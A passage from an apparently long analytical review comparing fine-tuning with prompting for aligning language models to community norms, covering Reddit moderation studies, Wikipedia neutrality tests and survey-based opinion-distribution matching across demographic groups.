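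Real scores may not follow bell curves, so this is only an estimate. Zhan and colleagues report an AUROC, which should not depend on the cutoff, for two forums: about 0.79 for the trained Mistral and 0.69 for GPT-4o. But these figures nearly equal the models' average accuracies in the same forums, 78% and 68%, as happens when AUROC is computed from yes-or-no answers. They therefore don't show whether GPT-4o could rank comments well.

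### Adding examples, and borrowing another forum's model

Zhan and colleagues also tried putting two or four randomly chosen examples in the prompt, but only in the five forums where the large models already did best. Four examples raised GPT-4o's average accuracy there from 75.0% to 75.4% and Command R+'s from 68.3% to 72.7%, but lowered GPT-4o-mini's from 75.9% to 72.8%. The trained Mistral averaged 83.9% in the same forums. Four random examples can illustrate only a few of a forum's rules, so their limited benefit is unsurprising.

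A longer written policy did not help much on Wikipedia either. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) asked three models, including GPT-4, whether each of 300 edits broke Wikipedia's rule on neutral language. Wikipedia's editors had judged that half of them did. The researchers tried three definitions of neutrality, including the official policy, each with and without ten examples. No combination got more than about 64% right, and the differences between prompts were not statistically significant for any model. The models often relied on strong words to judge bias. For example, GPT-4 called a sentence biased because it contained "hypocrite", although the sentence only reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama one.

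This result is evidence against the idea that prompts are enough for well-documented norms. Wikipedia explains its neutrality policy at great length, and language models train on Wikipedia. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that models may learn a general idea of neutrality so thoroughly that only changing their weights could adapt it to one community, but they didn't train a model to test this. The task is also hard for people. In an earlier study they cite, crowdworkers picked out the biased word in a Wikipedia edit only 37% of the time.

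GPT-4 also rewrote biased edits. It removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, but made many other changes. Crowdworkers judged its versions more neutral than the editors' in about 70% of comparisons. Its rewrites may therefore fit the public's idea of neutrality better than that of Wikipedia's editors, whose approval they would need.

A new forum has no record of decisions to train on, but it could borrow a model trained on another forum's decisions. Zhan and colleagues examined this in detail for three forums. The best borrowed model scored 75% in r/IAmA, 65% in r/askscience and 80% in r/movies, at least matching the best prompted model each time. However, they chose the best model using the test results, which a new forum would not have. The average borrowed model scored 64%, 58% and 69%, while prompted GPT-4o scored 73%, 54% and 80%, so a forum that would otherwise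 borrow a model at random would usually do better by prompting GPT-4o.

Choosing well would also be hard. Zhan and colleagues checked whether models transferred better between forums with similar sizes, descriptions or rules. Only 4 of their 135 correlations were statistically significant, fewer than the roughly seven expected by chance.

### Comments that members value

Removed comments show only what a forum will not tolerate. To test whether models can recognize what members value, Goyal and colleagues collected 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit forums about games, science, advice, politics and general questions. In each forum, they took equal numbers of comments from the top 5% by score (upvotes minus downvotes) and from below the 70th percentile. Leaving out the comments in between makes the task easier than ranking a real discussion.

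| Method | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o, three examples | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o, list of basic human values | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, forum description and preceding comment | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Trained 4-billion-parameter models, comment only | 0.64–0.65 | 0.42–0.43 |
| The same, with forum description and preceding comment | 0.70–0.71 | 0.48–0.49 |
| Trained encoder | 0.74 | 0.72 |

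The encoder, a small model that classifies text instead of writing it, also received measurements of each comment, such as its politeness and readability. A simple statistical classifier using such measurements and a numerical summary of the text scored 0.69, also higher than every prompt. GPT-5-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, did worse than GPT-4o.

Goyal and colleagues read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes. The model often rejected short, funny or mildly profane comments as low-effort, and it dismissed inside jokes on gaming forums as irrelevant. It also undervalued accounts of personal experience. In r/AskHistorians it made the opposite mistake, approving answers that sounded authoritative but were wrong. CommunityBench, a broader test that they cite, also found that models have difficulty with the preferences of particular communities.

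Supportive and polite language was the strongest sign of a valued comment in the advice forums, but counted slightly against a comment in the gaming forums. A moderator could easily put some of these preferences in a prompt, for example by writing that short jokes and swearing are welcome, but Goyal and colleagues gave the models only each forum's public description.

The small trained models score no higher on F1 than the best prompt when both see only the comment. Both score below 0.67, the F1 a model would get by approving every comment, since half of the comments are valued. Their F1 therefore mostly reflects how rarely they approve comments, so the scores in the table are less comparable than they look.

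The AUROC figures have a different problem. Goyal and colleagues write that the language models returned only labels, but the small trained models' scores can't come from labels alone, because an AUROC of 0.71 would then require an F1 of at least 0.59, and the reported F1 is 0.49. AUROC computed from labels is the average of recall and the share of other comments correctly rejected. A model that rejected all the other comments would need a recall of 0.42 to average 0.71, which gives an F1 of 2 × 0.42/1.42 = 0.59. A model with false alarms would need a higher recall, and its F1 would be higher still.

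The likely explanation is that the researchers computed AUROC from probabilities for the small models and from labels for the prompted ones, though their appendix leaves this unclear. If so, the comparison is biased towards training, because labels discard the ranking among comments given the same label. GPT-4o's scores with the plain prompt imply that it approved of 29% of the valued comments and 13% of the others. Under the bell-curve assumption used above, a model with those rates would have an AUROC of about 0.66 if it returned probabilities. Gemma, the better of the two small models, scored 0.65 after training. Training may have given it no advantage in ranking over the larger prompted model, although matching a much larger model would still be useful. The encoder would still lead by about 0.08.

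It is also unclear how much of what the models learned was specific to each forum. A single encoder trained on all 15 forums scored 0.73, only 0.01 less than separate encoders. It may have learned what Reddit users like in general, or recognized each forum from the subject of the comment. For the small language models, the paper describes training on community-specific data but lists community-specific LoRA as future work.

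Upvotes are an imperfect sign of a community's values. Early comments get more votes because more people see them, and people tend to upvote what others have upvoted. Neither kind of model was given the time a comment was posted. A joke can also be popular in a forum whose regular members wish there were fewer jokes.

Both Reddit comparisons use comments from May 2016 to February 2017, and both probably favour training over prompting. The training and test comments come from the same months, so a trained model can learn which topics were causing trouble at the time. Zhan and colleagues also took the rules for their prompts from Reddit when they ran the study, years after the moderators made their decisions. If a forum had changed its rules since then, the prompt didn't match the rules its moderators had applied.

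### How high a score is possible

No method can predict moderators' decisions perfectly if the moderators disagree with each other. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) studied five years of public moderation logs from 24 Reddit forums, covering 4.3 million approvals and removals. It calls a case disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, took opposite actions on it. Disputed cases account for 13.5% of the actions.

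Suppose that a perfect method gets every undisputed case right and can only guess on the disputed ones. Its accuracy would be

0.865 + 0.135 × 0.5 = 0.93

This may be too pessimistic, because many disputes are a person correcting a bot. One bot removed a comment containing "entrenched" because "tren" was on its list of banned terms about transgender topics. A good model could get such cases right. The paper's figures conflict on how common these corrections are, since 54% of disputed actions are in cases with only human moderators, but only 8% of disputes begin and end with a human. If only disputes between people are unpredictable, the limit is between 96% and 99%.

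On the other hand, most comments never get a second look, so the logs miss a lot of disagreement. A moderator may also know that a user has a history of trolling, which the text of the comment doesn't show. The real limit for a model that reads only the comment is probably lower than 93%, but nobody has measured it.

If the best attainable score is 93%, training closes 44% of the gap between prompted GPT-4o and that limit in Zhan and colleagues' study, since (77.9 − 65.8)/(93 − 65.8) = 0.44. It closes 52% of the gap between the untrained Mistral and the limit. Both shares are approximate because the disagreement figures come from different forums, many of them political. The trained Mistral scores 91.6% in r/changemyview, a debating forum, which is close to the limit, but only 64.9% in r/AskReddit.

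Prompted models do badly even on cases that human moderators don't dispute, so disagreement does not explain their poor results. Alipour and colleagues gave six models each forum's description and rules and had them decide 24,000 cases. They measured performance by macro-F1, the average of the F1 for approvals and the F1 for removals, on which guessing gets about 0.50. The models scored 0.39 to 0.52 on disputes between human moderators and only 0.58 to 0.61 on cases that moderators had settled without dispute. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.59 on the undisputed cases, about the same as a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

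Some of the undisputed cases may be impossible to predict from the rules. Almost 40% of the comments were in the logs because moderators had put a whole discussion under review, so a harmless comment could be removed along with the rest. If this was also common in 2016, it would help explain the advantage of training. A trained model can learn which discussions moderators tended to shut down, but a model given only the rules and two comments lacks that information.

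### Newer models and written policies

Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested several recent models, including Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6, on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. They compared prompts containing the network's written policy of about 3,000 words with prompts containing about 100 of its past decisions.

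On randomly chosen posts, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60 with the policy and 0.59 with the examples, and GPT-5.6 had 0.41 and 0.42. Bluesky's own moderation system had 0.22. These figures are imprecise because only 27 of the 1,000 posts broke the policy. The models flagged far too many posts when given only the names and short definitions of the forbidden categories, and detailed instructions helped by making them less strict. The under-flagging seen on Reddit is therefore not a fixed property of prompted models.

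The Bluesky test is easier for prompted models than the Reddit tests in one important way. Majumdar and colleagues labelled the posts themselves by applying the written policy, so a model did not have to guess at unwritten norms. They did not train a model on Bluesky's decisions, so their results can't show whether training would have done better.

They did test models that other developers had trained for moderation. Llama Guard, which Meta trained on its own list of harms, scored 0.14 on the random posts when given that list and 0.24 when given Bluesky's policy. The general model it was made from scored 0.44 with Bluesky's policy. Shieldstral, which its developers trained to follow whatever policy it receives, flagged a third of all posts and so scored 0.13, compared with 0.35 for the model it was made from. Training on somebody else's standards can therefore make a model less able to follow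 a particular community's.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is also meant to work with any policy. A developer supplies written rules, and the model reasons about them and explains its decision (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026, *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*). *SafePyramid* (2026) tests it this way on conversations, but neither paper tests it against an online community's past decisions. The Shieldstral result is a reason not to assume that it would predict those decisions well.

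Neumann and colleagues argue that written rules would not be enough even with a better model. Moderators learn what a rule means by discussing hard cases, and members can appeal. If a model takes over the decisions, moderators lose practice and may start to write rules to suit the model instead of the members. This serious concern applies to trained models too. A trained model would also keep enforcing the norms it was trained on until somebody collected new decisions and retrained it.

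### Which view the results favour

Training clearly beats a short prompt on these tests. For the same model, training improves the prediction of removals by about 17 percentage points, or about 10 if the prompted model also gets a good cutoff. At predicting what members value, the small language models may be no better than GPT-4o, and the encoder is modestly better. Together, these results moderately support the training view.

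The Reddit comparison is much weaker evidence against the selection view, because the prompts contained at most four examples and training used thousands. Retrieval can narrow that difference. *Case as Judge* (2026) tested a system that finds similar cases and decides by a vote over their outcomes, with no training, on comments from three controversial Reddit forums. Its precision was 87% to 90% and its recall 90% to 92%, while a prompt with a few examples scored between 65% and 71% on both. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), retrieved decisions raised one model's scores by 5 to 22 points but helped another much less. Neither result includes a comparison with a model trained on the same forums, but both suggest that much of training's advantage could come from having more examples.

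The mixed view predicts that the advantage of training will vary between forums, and it does.

| Forum | GPT-4o, prompt only | Mistral NeMo, trained | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/movies | 79.8% | 83.2% | 3.4 |
| r/AskReddit | 60.2% | 64.9% | 4.7 |
| r/politics | 74.2% | 79.3% | 5.1 |
| r/changemyview | 76.6% | 91.6% | 15.0 |
| r/AskHistorians | 59.2% | 76.9% | 17.7 |
| r/askscience | 54.1% | 74.5% | 20.4 |
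| r/anime | 52.9% | 74.3% | 21.4 |

GPT-4o caught only 25% of the comments that moderators had removed from r/AskHistorians and 13% of those removed from r/askscience. This is not what the mixed view predicts, since both forums have detailed public rules and years of public discussion for a prompt to draw on. Moderators there remove many polite comments for being off topic or poorly supported. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) also found that prompted models do poorly on rules that go beyond incivility and hate speech. A prompt may work best where a forum's norms resemble the model's default values, regardless of how much the forum has written down.

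## Matching the spread of opinion within a group

In the Reddit tests, each comment had one outcome for a model to predict, but members of a community disagree on most questions of value. In the World Values Survey, people rate how important God is in their lives from 1 to 10. The average American answer is 6.7, but 39% of Americans choose 10 and a smaller group chooses 1. A model that always answered 7 would be close to the average but would not match most Americans' answers.

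In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) had Google's Gemma3-12B answer the question 100 times as each of 63 personas from the United States, Slovakia and China, such as an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. The model mostly answered 7 for nearly every persona, although 52% of Chinese respondents answer 1. The software that ran the model may have made its answers more uniform.

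### Why a prompt brings out one typical answer

A prompt that names a group describes what its members have in common, and a model that has to give one answer tends to give the most probable one. Reading the model's probabilities instead of its answer helps less than one might expect. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) found that these probabilities concentrate on a single option, usually next to the one that most people choose. The Wasserstein distance penalizes this error only lightly, because much of the misplaced probability is just one option away from where it should be.

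Post-training makes the problem worse. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) measures how much of a population's spread a model keeps by dividing the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of the people's answers. A ratio of 1 is ideal. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored 1.22, so its answers varied slightly too much. After supervised fine-tuning on general instructions, the ratio fell to 0.59, and the model predicted individuals' answers only 0.9 percentage points more accurately. Later stages of post-training did not restore the spread. This fits the overconfidence that Sorensen and colleagues found in post-trained models.

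### Training on the whole spread

Suh and colleagues trained models to predict how opinion divides within a group. Their 3,229 training questions came from the American Trends Panel, a series of polls by the Pew Research Center. For each of 22 groups, such as Southerners, Republicans or Hindus, they calculated the share of members who chose each answer. This gave about 70,000 examples, each showing how one group answered one question. They kept another 133 questions, from the General Social Survey, for testing, and called the full set of 3,362 questions SubPOP.

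The prompt first states the group as if the model had already answered a question about itself, for example by saying that it lives in the South. The poll question follows, and the model's probabilities for the letters A, B, C and so on are its prediction. LoRA training then adjusts the model to reduce the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the group's shares p and the model's probabilities q:

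KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) × ln[p(a)/q(a)]

The sum runs over the answers a, weighting each by the share of people who gave it. The logarithm grows without limit as the model's probability for an answer approaches zero, so ignoring a minority can greatly increase the loss. Suppose a group splits 10/40/30/20 and the model puts 97% on the second answer and 1% on each of the others. The answer that 20% of people gave contributes 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.01) = 0.60, and the total loss is 1.50. An even spread over the four answers has a loss of 0.11. An answer that nobody gave adds nothing directly, so missing real opinions raises the loss more than inventing a few does.

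Suh and colleagues tested the trained models on OpinionQA, a separate set of about 500 contentious questions from the same polling series. The table gives the results for Llama-3-70B, their largest model. The last column shows the share of the gap closed, starting from an even spread of answers.

| Method | Distance | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread over the answers | 0.178 | 0% |
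| Prompt to answer "as if" in the group | 0.209 | −21% |
| Five retrieved examples | 0.166 | 8% |
| Group stated in the first person | 0.143 | 24% |
| Group stated as an earlier answer | 0.138 | 27% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.094 | 57% |
| Two samples of the same people | 0.031 | 100% |

The best prompt closes (0.178 − 0.138)/(0.178 − 0.031) = 27% of the gap, and training closes about twice as much, 0.084/0.147 = 57%. But the results for the three ways of naming the group differ by up to 0.071, which is more than the 0.044 between the best of them and training. Since changing one sentence has such a large effect, a wider search might well have found a better prompt.

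Prompting also gained more from a better model than training did. With the much smaller Llama-2-7B, the best prompt closed only 3% of the gap, while training closed 49%. Training therefore led prompting by 46 points with the small model and 30 with the large one. The lead may have narrowed partly because Suh and colleagues did not search for good training settings for the 70-billion-parameter model.

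### Why examples made the prompt worse

Llama-3-70B matched a group's opinions less closely when the prompt included five examples of how the group had answered similar questions than when it included none. The same happened on OpinionQA with all four models. One reason is that adding examples also changed the task. The researchers read the probabilities of the answer letters when the prompt had no examples, but when it had them, the model had to write out a percentage for every answer in a rigid notation. Suh and colleagues think this notation may have hurt the model's performance.

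The models were also base models, with no training in following such formats. When *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) tests base models, it averages several written-out distributions because these models' answers vary more than those of post-trained models. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) tested ten models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families and found that the method of drawing answers can itself matter a great deal.

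The examples could also mislead the model, because the retrieval system chose questions with similar wording, and people may answer such questions in different ways. In one of the paper's sample prompts, the target question is how well white Americans think Hispanic and Asian people get along. Two of the three examples are about whether designers of artificial intelligence consider the views of Asian or Hispanic adults, and about half of white Americans had answered "not sure". A model that copied this pattern would greatly overestimate how many white Americans are unsure about relations between Hispanic and Asian people.

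The result is therefore weak evidence against examples in general. On the General Social Survey, examples reduced Mistral-7B's distance from 0.187 to 0.175 but increased Llama-3-70B's from 0.160 to 0.182.

### New groups, topics and surveys

A community that wants to use such a model may not be among the groups it was trained on. For Llama-2-7B, training closed an average of 47% of the gap between the prompt and the floor for the 22 training groups, and 43% for unseen groups, which included every age group. The gain was smallest for people whose race was listed as "other" (28%) and for Orthodox Christians (30%).

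The improvement also held on new topics. Llama-2-7B's distance fell by two thirds on questions about trust in science but by only a quarter on questions about guns, a topic the training polls did not focus on. On the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs, training closed 64% of Llama-3-70B's gap, while the best prompt closed 27%. That is a good result for a new survey, but the respondents were still Americans answering multiple-choice questions.

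The trained model might have learned only how Americans in general answer polls, whatever group the prompt names. To check this, Suh and colleagues named one group in the prompt and compared the prediction with the answers of another. If the model uses the group's name, its prediction should fit the named group best and fit other groups less well the more they differ from it. Llama-2-7B showed this pattern only after training, so training made the prompt work better in this model. The pattern held even across six levels of education, only two of which were in its training data.

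If the mixed view is right, training should help most with groups that public text covers poorly. The results for Llama-3-70B don't show this clearly. Training closed 57% of the gap between prompting and the floor for Americans with incomes under $30,000, but also 51% for those with incomes of $100,000 or more. It closed only 33% for Muslims and 24% for Hindus, though the estimates for such small groups are noisy.

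Training on a quarter of the questions and answers gave the three smaller models 72% to 78% of their full improvement. A quarter is still many thousands of pairs, which only a large organization could collect. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) describes a cheaper method for new questions that further trains a model, already trained on surveys, on a small number of responses to the new question.

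### When training flattens a group

Training can also remove disagreement. When Suh and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on only the most popular answer in each group, its distance on OpinionQA was 0.163, hardly better than the 0.173 it reached with a prompt. Training on the share of each group that chose each answer reduced the distance to 0.106. Both training runs used the same questions and groups, so the difference came from what the model had to predict.

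Ziaei's results show how easily a study can miss this. The models predicted how individual people in 12 countries had answered the World Values Survey, using descriptions of about 60 words that covered each person's age, religion and general outlook. Ziaei trained several models on up to 100,000 answers to 15 questions and tested them on six others.

| Model | Accuracy | Distance in answer steps | Spread kept |
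|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B base, prompt only | 50.3% | 0.52 | 1.22 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, prompt only | 51.0% | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Tulu 3 70B, prompt only | 49.7% | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Tulu 3 70B, trained on the survey | 57.9% | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Tulu 3 is a post-trained version of the same Llama model. Survey training made it more accurate and brought its answers closer to the real distributions, but also narrowed their spread. The trained model kept 70% to 87% of the spread in rich Western countries but only 11% in Nigeria, where its simulated respondents hardly disagreed with each other. As a baseline for accuracy, always giving each question's most common answer would be right 52.6% of the time.

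The prompted base model matched the distributions at least as well as the trained one, with a distance of 0.52 against 0.55, a difference well within the margin of error. Given SubPOP, one would expect the trained model to do better. The most likely reason it didn't is the training method. Ziaei trained Tulu with DPO, which rewards a model for preferring one answer to another but not for matching the share of the group that chose each answer. The KL loss does reward matching those shares, as does ordinary cross-entropy, which *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) uses to fine-tune on OpinionQA. Both losses are lowest when the model's distribution equals the group's.

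Some narrowing is unavoidable in Ziaei's main test because the models always gave their most probable answer, and a single answer can't represent two people who fit the same description but disagree. Sampling answers in proportion to the model's probabilities would fix this if those probabilities were right. But when Ziaei sampled this way from the trained Tulu, fewer than 4% of its answers changed and the ratio rose only from 0.50 to 0.51, because the model's probabilities had become far too concentrated on its top answers.

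Raising a model's temperature setting makes its less probable answers more frequent, which can correct overconfidence only up to a point. It brings the probabilities closer together but keeps their order. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* points out that no temperature will make the prediction match if the model ranks "agree" above "disagree" and the group leans the other way. Overconfidence was a large part of the problem in SubPOP, though. The chat version of Llama-2-7B scored 0.308 with a prompt, far worse than an even spread, because it put most of its probability on one letter. After training it scored 0.109, about the same as the trained base model. The selection view can reasonably explain some of that improvement, since spreading out a model's answers requires no new knowledge of the group.

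### Newer models

Ziaei's tests show little sign that prompting has caught up since SubPOP, which used models from 2023 and 2024, although the trend from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3-70B might suggest that it has. With a prompt alone, GPT-5.4-mini had a distance of 0.57, Claude Opus 4 had 0.68 and Gemma 4 31B had 0.72, all worse than the base version of Llama 3.1 from 2024. General ability does not seem to help much here if post-training has narrowed a model's answers.

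Better prompts help newer models, but unpredictably. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Of its 24 comparisons, 15 showed a clear improvement in the predicted distribution and 2 a clear deterioration. On one survey question, the same change helped one model and hurt another. A community would have to test a prompt on the model it uses and retest it after switching models.

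*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) fine-tunes a newer model, Qwen3-14B, with LoRA on individual respondents' answers. It then samples at a temperature of 0.6, which favours the most probable answers and tends to narrow the spread. That may matter less here because the method combines the predictions with answers from real people. It remains unclear how much better fine-tuning would do than the best prompt on the strongest current models.

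### Subgroups within one country

In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 2,012 Singaporeans' answers to 214 questions from the World Values Survey. They divided the respondents into 98 overlapping subgroups by age, sex, ethnicity and religion, then had models predict each subgroup's most common answer. GPT-4.1 was right 57.4% of the time when the prompt named the subgroup.

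The researchers then used LoRA to train seven open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 50 of the subgroups and tested them on the other 48. Average accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points, from 45.0% to 62.4%. This is a relative gain of 39%, though the paper calls it an improvement of 17.4%. The Singaporean-made Sailor2-8B rose from 35.6% to 72.0%, well above GPT-4.1, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini gained only 3 points.

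The test subgroups were largely the same as the groups used in training. The models trained on the answers of Buddhists and were tested on Chinese Buddhists, but 517 of the 525 Buddhists in the survey were Chinese. Similarly, 227 of the 236 Malays were Muslims. Training and testing also used the same 214 questions, and on 49 of them every subgroup preferred the same answer. The models may have learned Singapore's most common answers as much as the differences between its communities. SubPOP is much better evidence of generalization because its test questions were new.

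Tan and colleagues also report that training widened the disparity between subgroups, but whether it did depends on the measure. The relative gap in accuracy between the best and worst subgroups fell from 24% to 18%. On a measure that counts how far off each wrong answer is, the relative gap grew by 5.6 points. A relative gap can grow even when every subgroup improves, as happened with the subgroups defined by age and ethnicity. Average error for Malays aged 55 to 64, the worst-served group at the start, fell from 0.313 to 0.215. The difference between the worst and best subgroups shrank from 0.081 to 0.070, but it rose from 26% to 33% of the worst subgroup's error because the best-served subgroups improved more in proportion.

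Using one target answer per subgroup also leaves out everyone who disagrees with the subgroup's majority. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that this may silence minority views within a subgroup and recommend training on full distributions of answers.

### Moving the error to another group

After training, models matched some of the groups in Czolgowski and Iyasele's study less well. For each of two models, the researchers picked the five personas it had matched worst on the question about God, then used LoRA to train it on those personas' most common answers to about 200 non-religious questions. The Polish model Bielik-11B trained on five American personas, and its average distance from them on that question fell by 16.8%, from about 0.34 to 0.28. The Chinese model Qwen3-4B trained on five Chinese personas, and its distance from them rose by 13.9%.

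The training that improved Bielik also made it match some other groups less well. Its distance from Chinese personas rose by 50.2% on average, while its distance from Slovak personas, whose religiosity resembles that of Americans, fell by 10.4%. Before training, the five personas it matched worst were all American, and afterwards they were all older Chinese people. The average change across all 58 personas outside the training set was small and not statistically significant, so the average alone would not have shown these shifts.

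Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude that Bielik learned cultural patterns that carried over to religion, and they suggest that Qwen failed because it is smaller and has stronger defaults. A simpler explanation is that both models learned to give higher numbers. Bielik's answers moved up the scale for all three countries. Qwen's also moved up, closer to Americans' answers, even though it was trained on people who mostly answer 1. The study used only one test question and one prompt, so it can't show which explanation is right.

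Before training, Bielik gave low answers when prompted with Chinese personas, and training weakened that effect. In SubPOP, training strengthened the effect of naming a group. The results may differ because SubPOP used equal amounts of data for 22 contrasting groups, so the model could lower its loss only by using the group's name.

### Training without new information

Survey training gives a model both practice and facts about people. Xu, Leng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, offer a rough way to separate the two. Their method, CultureSPA, trains a model on its own answers. They had Llama-3-8B generate about 13,000 questions on values and answer each one, first without instructions and then as a person from each of 18 countries. They kept the cases where naming the country changed the answer and fine-tuned the model on those.

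In CultureSPA, training a model on its own answers raised its score from 66.22 to 67.29, where 100 is perfect agreement with each country's majority answers. Asking the untrained model to consider how the country's culture relates to others raised the score slightly more, to 67.50. Combining training with the best prompt raised it to 69.11. A small gain from training would be expected if it only makes the model use what it already knows more consistently. The small gain suggests that the much larger gains in SubPOP depended on the human data, but the two studies used different models and measures. CultureSPA also scores only majority answers, so it can't show whether the method preserves disagreement.

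In-context examples had mixed effects in this study. Adding the real answers to five similar questions raised the untrained model's score from 67.1 to 74.3 for Thailand and from 65.5 to 71.0 for China, but lowered it from 70.3 to 65.0 for the United States. The examples seem to have helped most where the model matched a country's opinions poorly without them.

### Predicting answers and holding values

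In all these studies, training teaches a model to choose letters or numbers on a questionnaire. One could object that this only makes the model better at predicting answers, since a pollster can predict how Buddhists will answer without being Buddhist.

Tan and colleagues have a partial reply. After training their models only on numbers, they asked them for conversational answers and had another model compare these with GPT-4.1's. The trained models won 2.2 percentage points more often than before training on whether an answer expressed the subgroup's actual position, and 1.1 points more often overall. Tan and colleagues infer that the training changed how the models represent a persona's values, not just which digit they produce.

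These changes are weak evidence for that conclusion, since they are small and several were not statistically significant. In the most favourable case, Sailor2's win rate on values rose from 34% to 42%, but it still lost most comparisons with GPT-4.1, which it had easily beaten at predicting the numbers. The judge also checked whether the text agreed with the survey answer, so a model could win by predicting that answer and then writing a paragraph around it. Conversational answers also can't show whether survey training changes a model's behaviour.

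Some uses only require a model to predict a group's opinions. A congregation, for example, might want to estimate how its members would divide over a new policy. But a model that speaks as a member of the congregation has to take a position, and under distributional pluralism that position would vary from one conversation to the next. Someone who talked to the model twice might find it inconsistent.

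## What richer prompts and retrieval add

In most of the comparisons so far, prompting did worse than training, but the prompts were short. Many contained only the group's name and the question, and few included more than five examples. If better prompts would have removed most of the gap, the selection view is right about those tests. Researchers have tried rewording the prompt, choosing its examples more carefully, spelling out a community's values and using a program to search for better instructions. Few of them also trained a model on the same material, so their results show how much better prompts improve on weak ones, but usually not whether training would still do better.

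### Predicting an answer and playing a part

Wedgwood and colleagues compared role-play and prediction on survey questions for 13 language-country pairs, such as Arabic and Egypt. They also tried a prompt that only mentioned the user's country. The table shows how much closer the model's answers were to the country's real answers with each wording than with the plain English questions.

| Model | "I am from Egypt" | "Answer as if you are from Egypt" | "How do you think someone from Egypt would answer?" |
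|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |

For GPT-5.4, role-play cut the distance by 9%, from 0.344 to 0.313, and prediction cut it by 21%, from 0.343 to 0.270. Prediction did better than role-play in all 13 pairs for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, but the difference in wording hardly affected Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both percentages understate what the prompts achieved, because no single answer can match a country whose people disagree.

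Prompting doesn't change the weights, so if GPT-5.4 predicts Egyptian answers better than it gives them in role-play, it has some knowledge of Egyptian opinion that the role-play prompt doesn't bring out. This elicitation gap favours the selection view. It is also a practical problem for a community that wants a model to speak as a member, not just forecast what members think. One could ask the model to predict the typical answer first and then speak accordingly, but Wedgwood and colleagues did not test this.

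The scoring may explain part of the difference. In the earlier example of a group that splits 10/40/30/20 over four ordered answers, a forecaster who always gives the second answer is 0.8 steps from the group's distribution. A role-player who knows the group perfectly and speaks for a randomly chosen member is 1.6, 0.8, 0.8 or 1.4 steps away, depending on whose answer it gives. Its average distance is

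0.1 × 1.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1.4 = 1.0

On the scale from 0 to 1, that is 0.33, compared with 0.27 for the forecaster. The difference of about 0.06 is larger than the 0.042 between GPT-5.4's two prompts, even though the role-player has as much knowledge as the forecaster. But models don't usually role-play like this. In Czolgowski and Iyasele's study, Gemma gave nearly every persona the same answer, so the scoring probably explains only some of the effect.

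Both prompts could also have been clearer. They asked for someone else's view but ended with a confusing instruction to pick the option closest to "your view" if unsure.

The gains came mostly from well-known contrasts between countries. GPT-5.4's predictions moved 0.187 closer on religion and science, and Jordan was its best country. It did much worse on trust in institutions, and missed how much Chinese people trust theirs. It gained only 0.010 for Great Britain and 0.025 for the United States, because its default answers for both countries needed smaller and more selective changes. Qwen's predictions for both were worse than its defaults. Naming a forum may achieve little, as with Britain, if the forum differs from its neighbours in subtle ways.

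### Naming the country

Role-play was the usual method when this research began. In 2024, Tao, Viberg and colleagues had OpenAI's models answer ten survey questions as an average person from each country. For the later models, this brought the answers closer to the actual survey answers in 71% to 81% of countries and territories. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and colleagues, 2024) found that the language of the prompt also mattered. On a measure that gives partial credit for near misses, GPT-3.5 scored 50.2% against Egyptian respondents' answers when asked in Arabic and 47.1% when asked in English. Llama 2, which was trained on little Arabic, did worse in Arabic. In Wedgwood and colleagues' newer test, translating the question without naming a country brought only Gemini's answers closer, by 0.012.

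*The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) tested eight newer models with prompts that named one of six countries. Seven of the eight moved closer to the named countries overall, but some only slightly. GPT-5 came near only to the United States, with its distance from American answers falling from 87.1 to 82.8. Claude Opus 4 did not come near any of the six. Across all eight models, naming the United States brought answers 13% closer to American ones, but naming France also brought them 12% closer to American ones. A prompt can therefore improve a model's fit with a country without using anything specific to that country. Suh and colleagues checked for this by comparing the predictions for each group with other groups' answers, and most studies of cultural prompting would be more convincing with the same check.

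### Retrieving examples that show a norm

In-context examples can contain information that a country's name does not. Choenni and Shutova (2025), in *Self-Alignment*, turned the World Values Survey into 237 two-way choices, such as whether religion is important or unimportant. On 117 of them, Llama-3-8B did not reliably give the majority answer of Americans. The researchers then put five other questions from the survey in the prompt, with the Americans' majority answers. With similarly worded questions, the model improved on 73% of the 117. Randomly chosen questions helped less, so the improvement depended partly on which examples were in the prompt.

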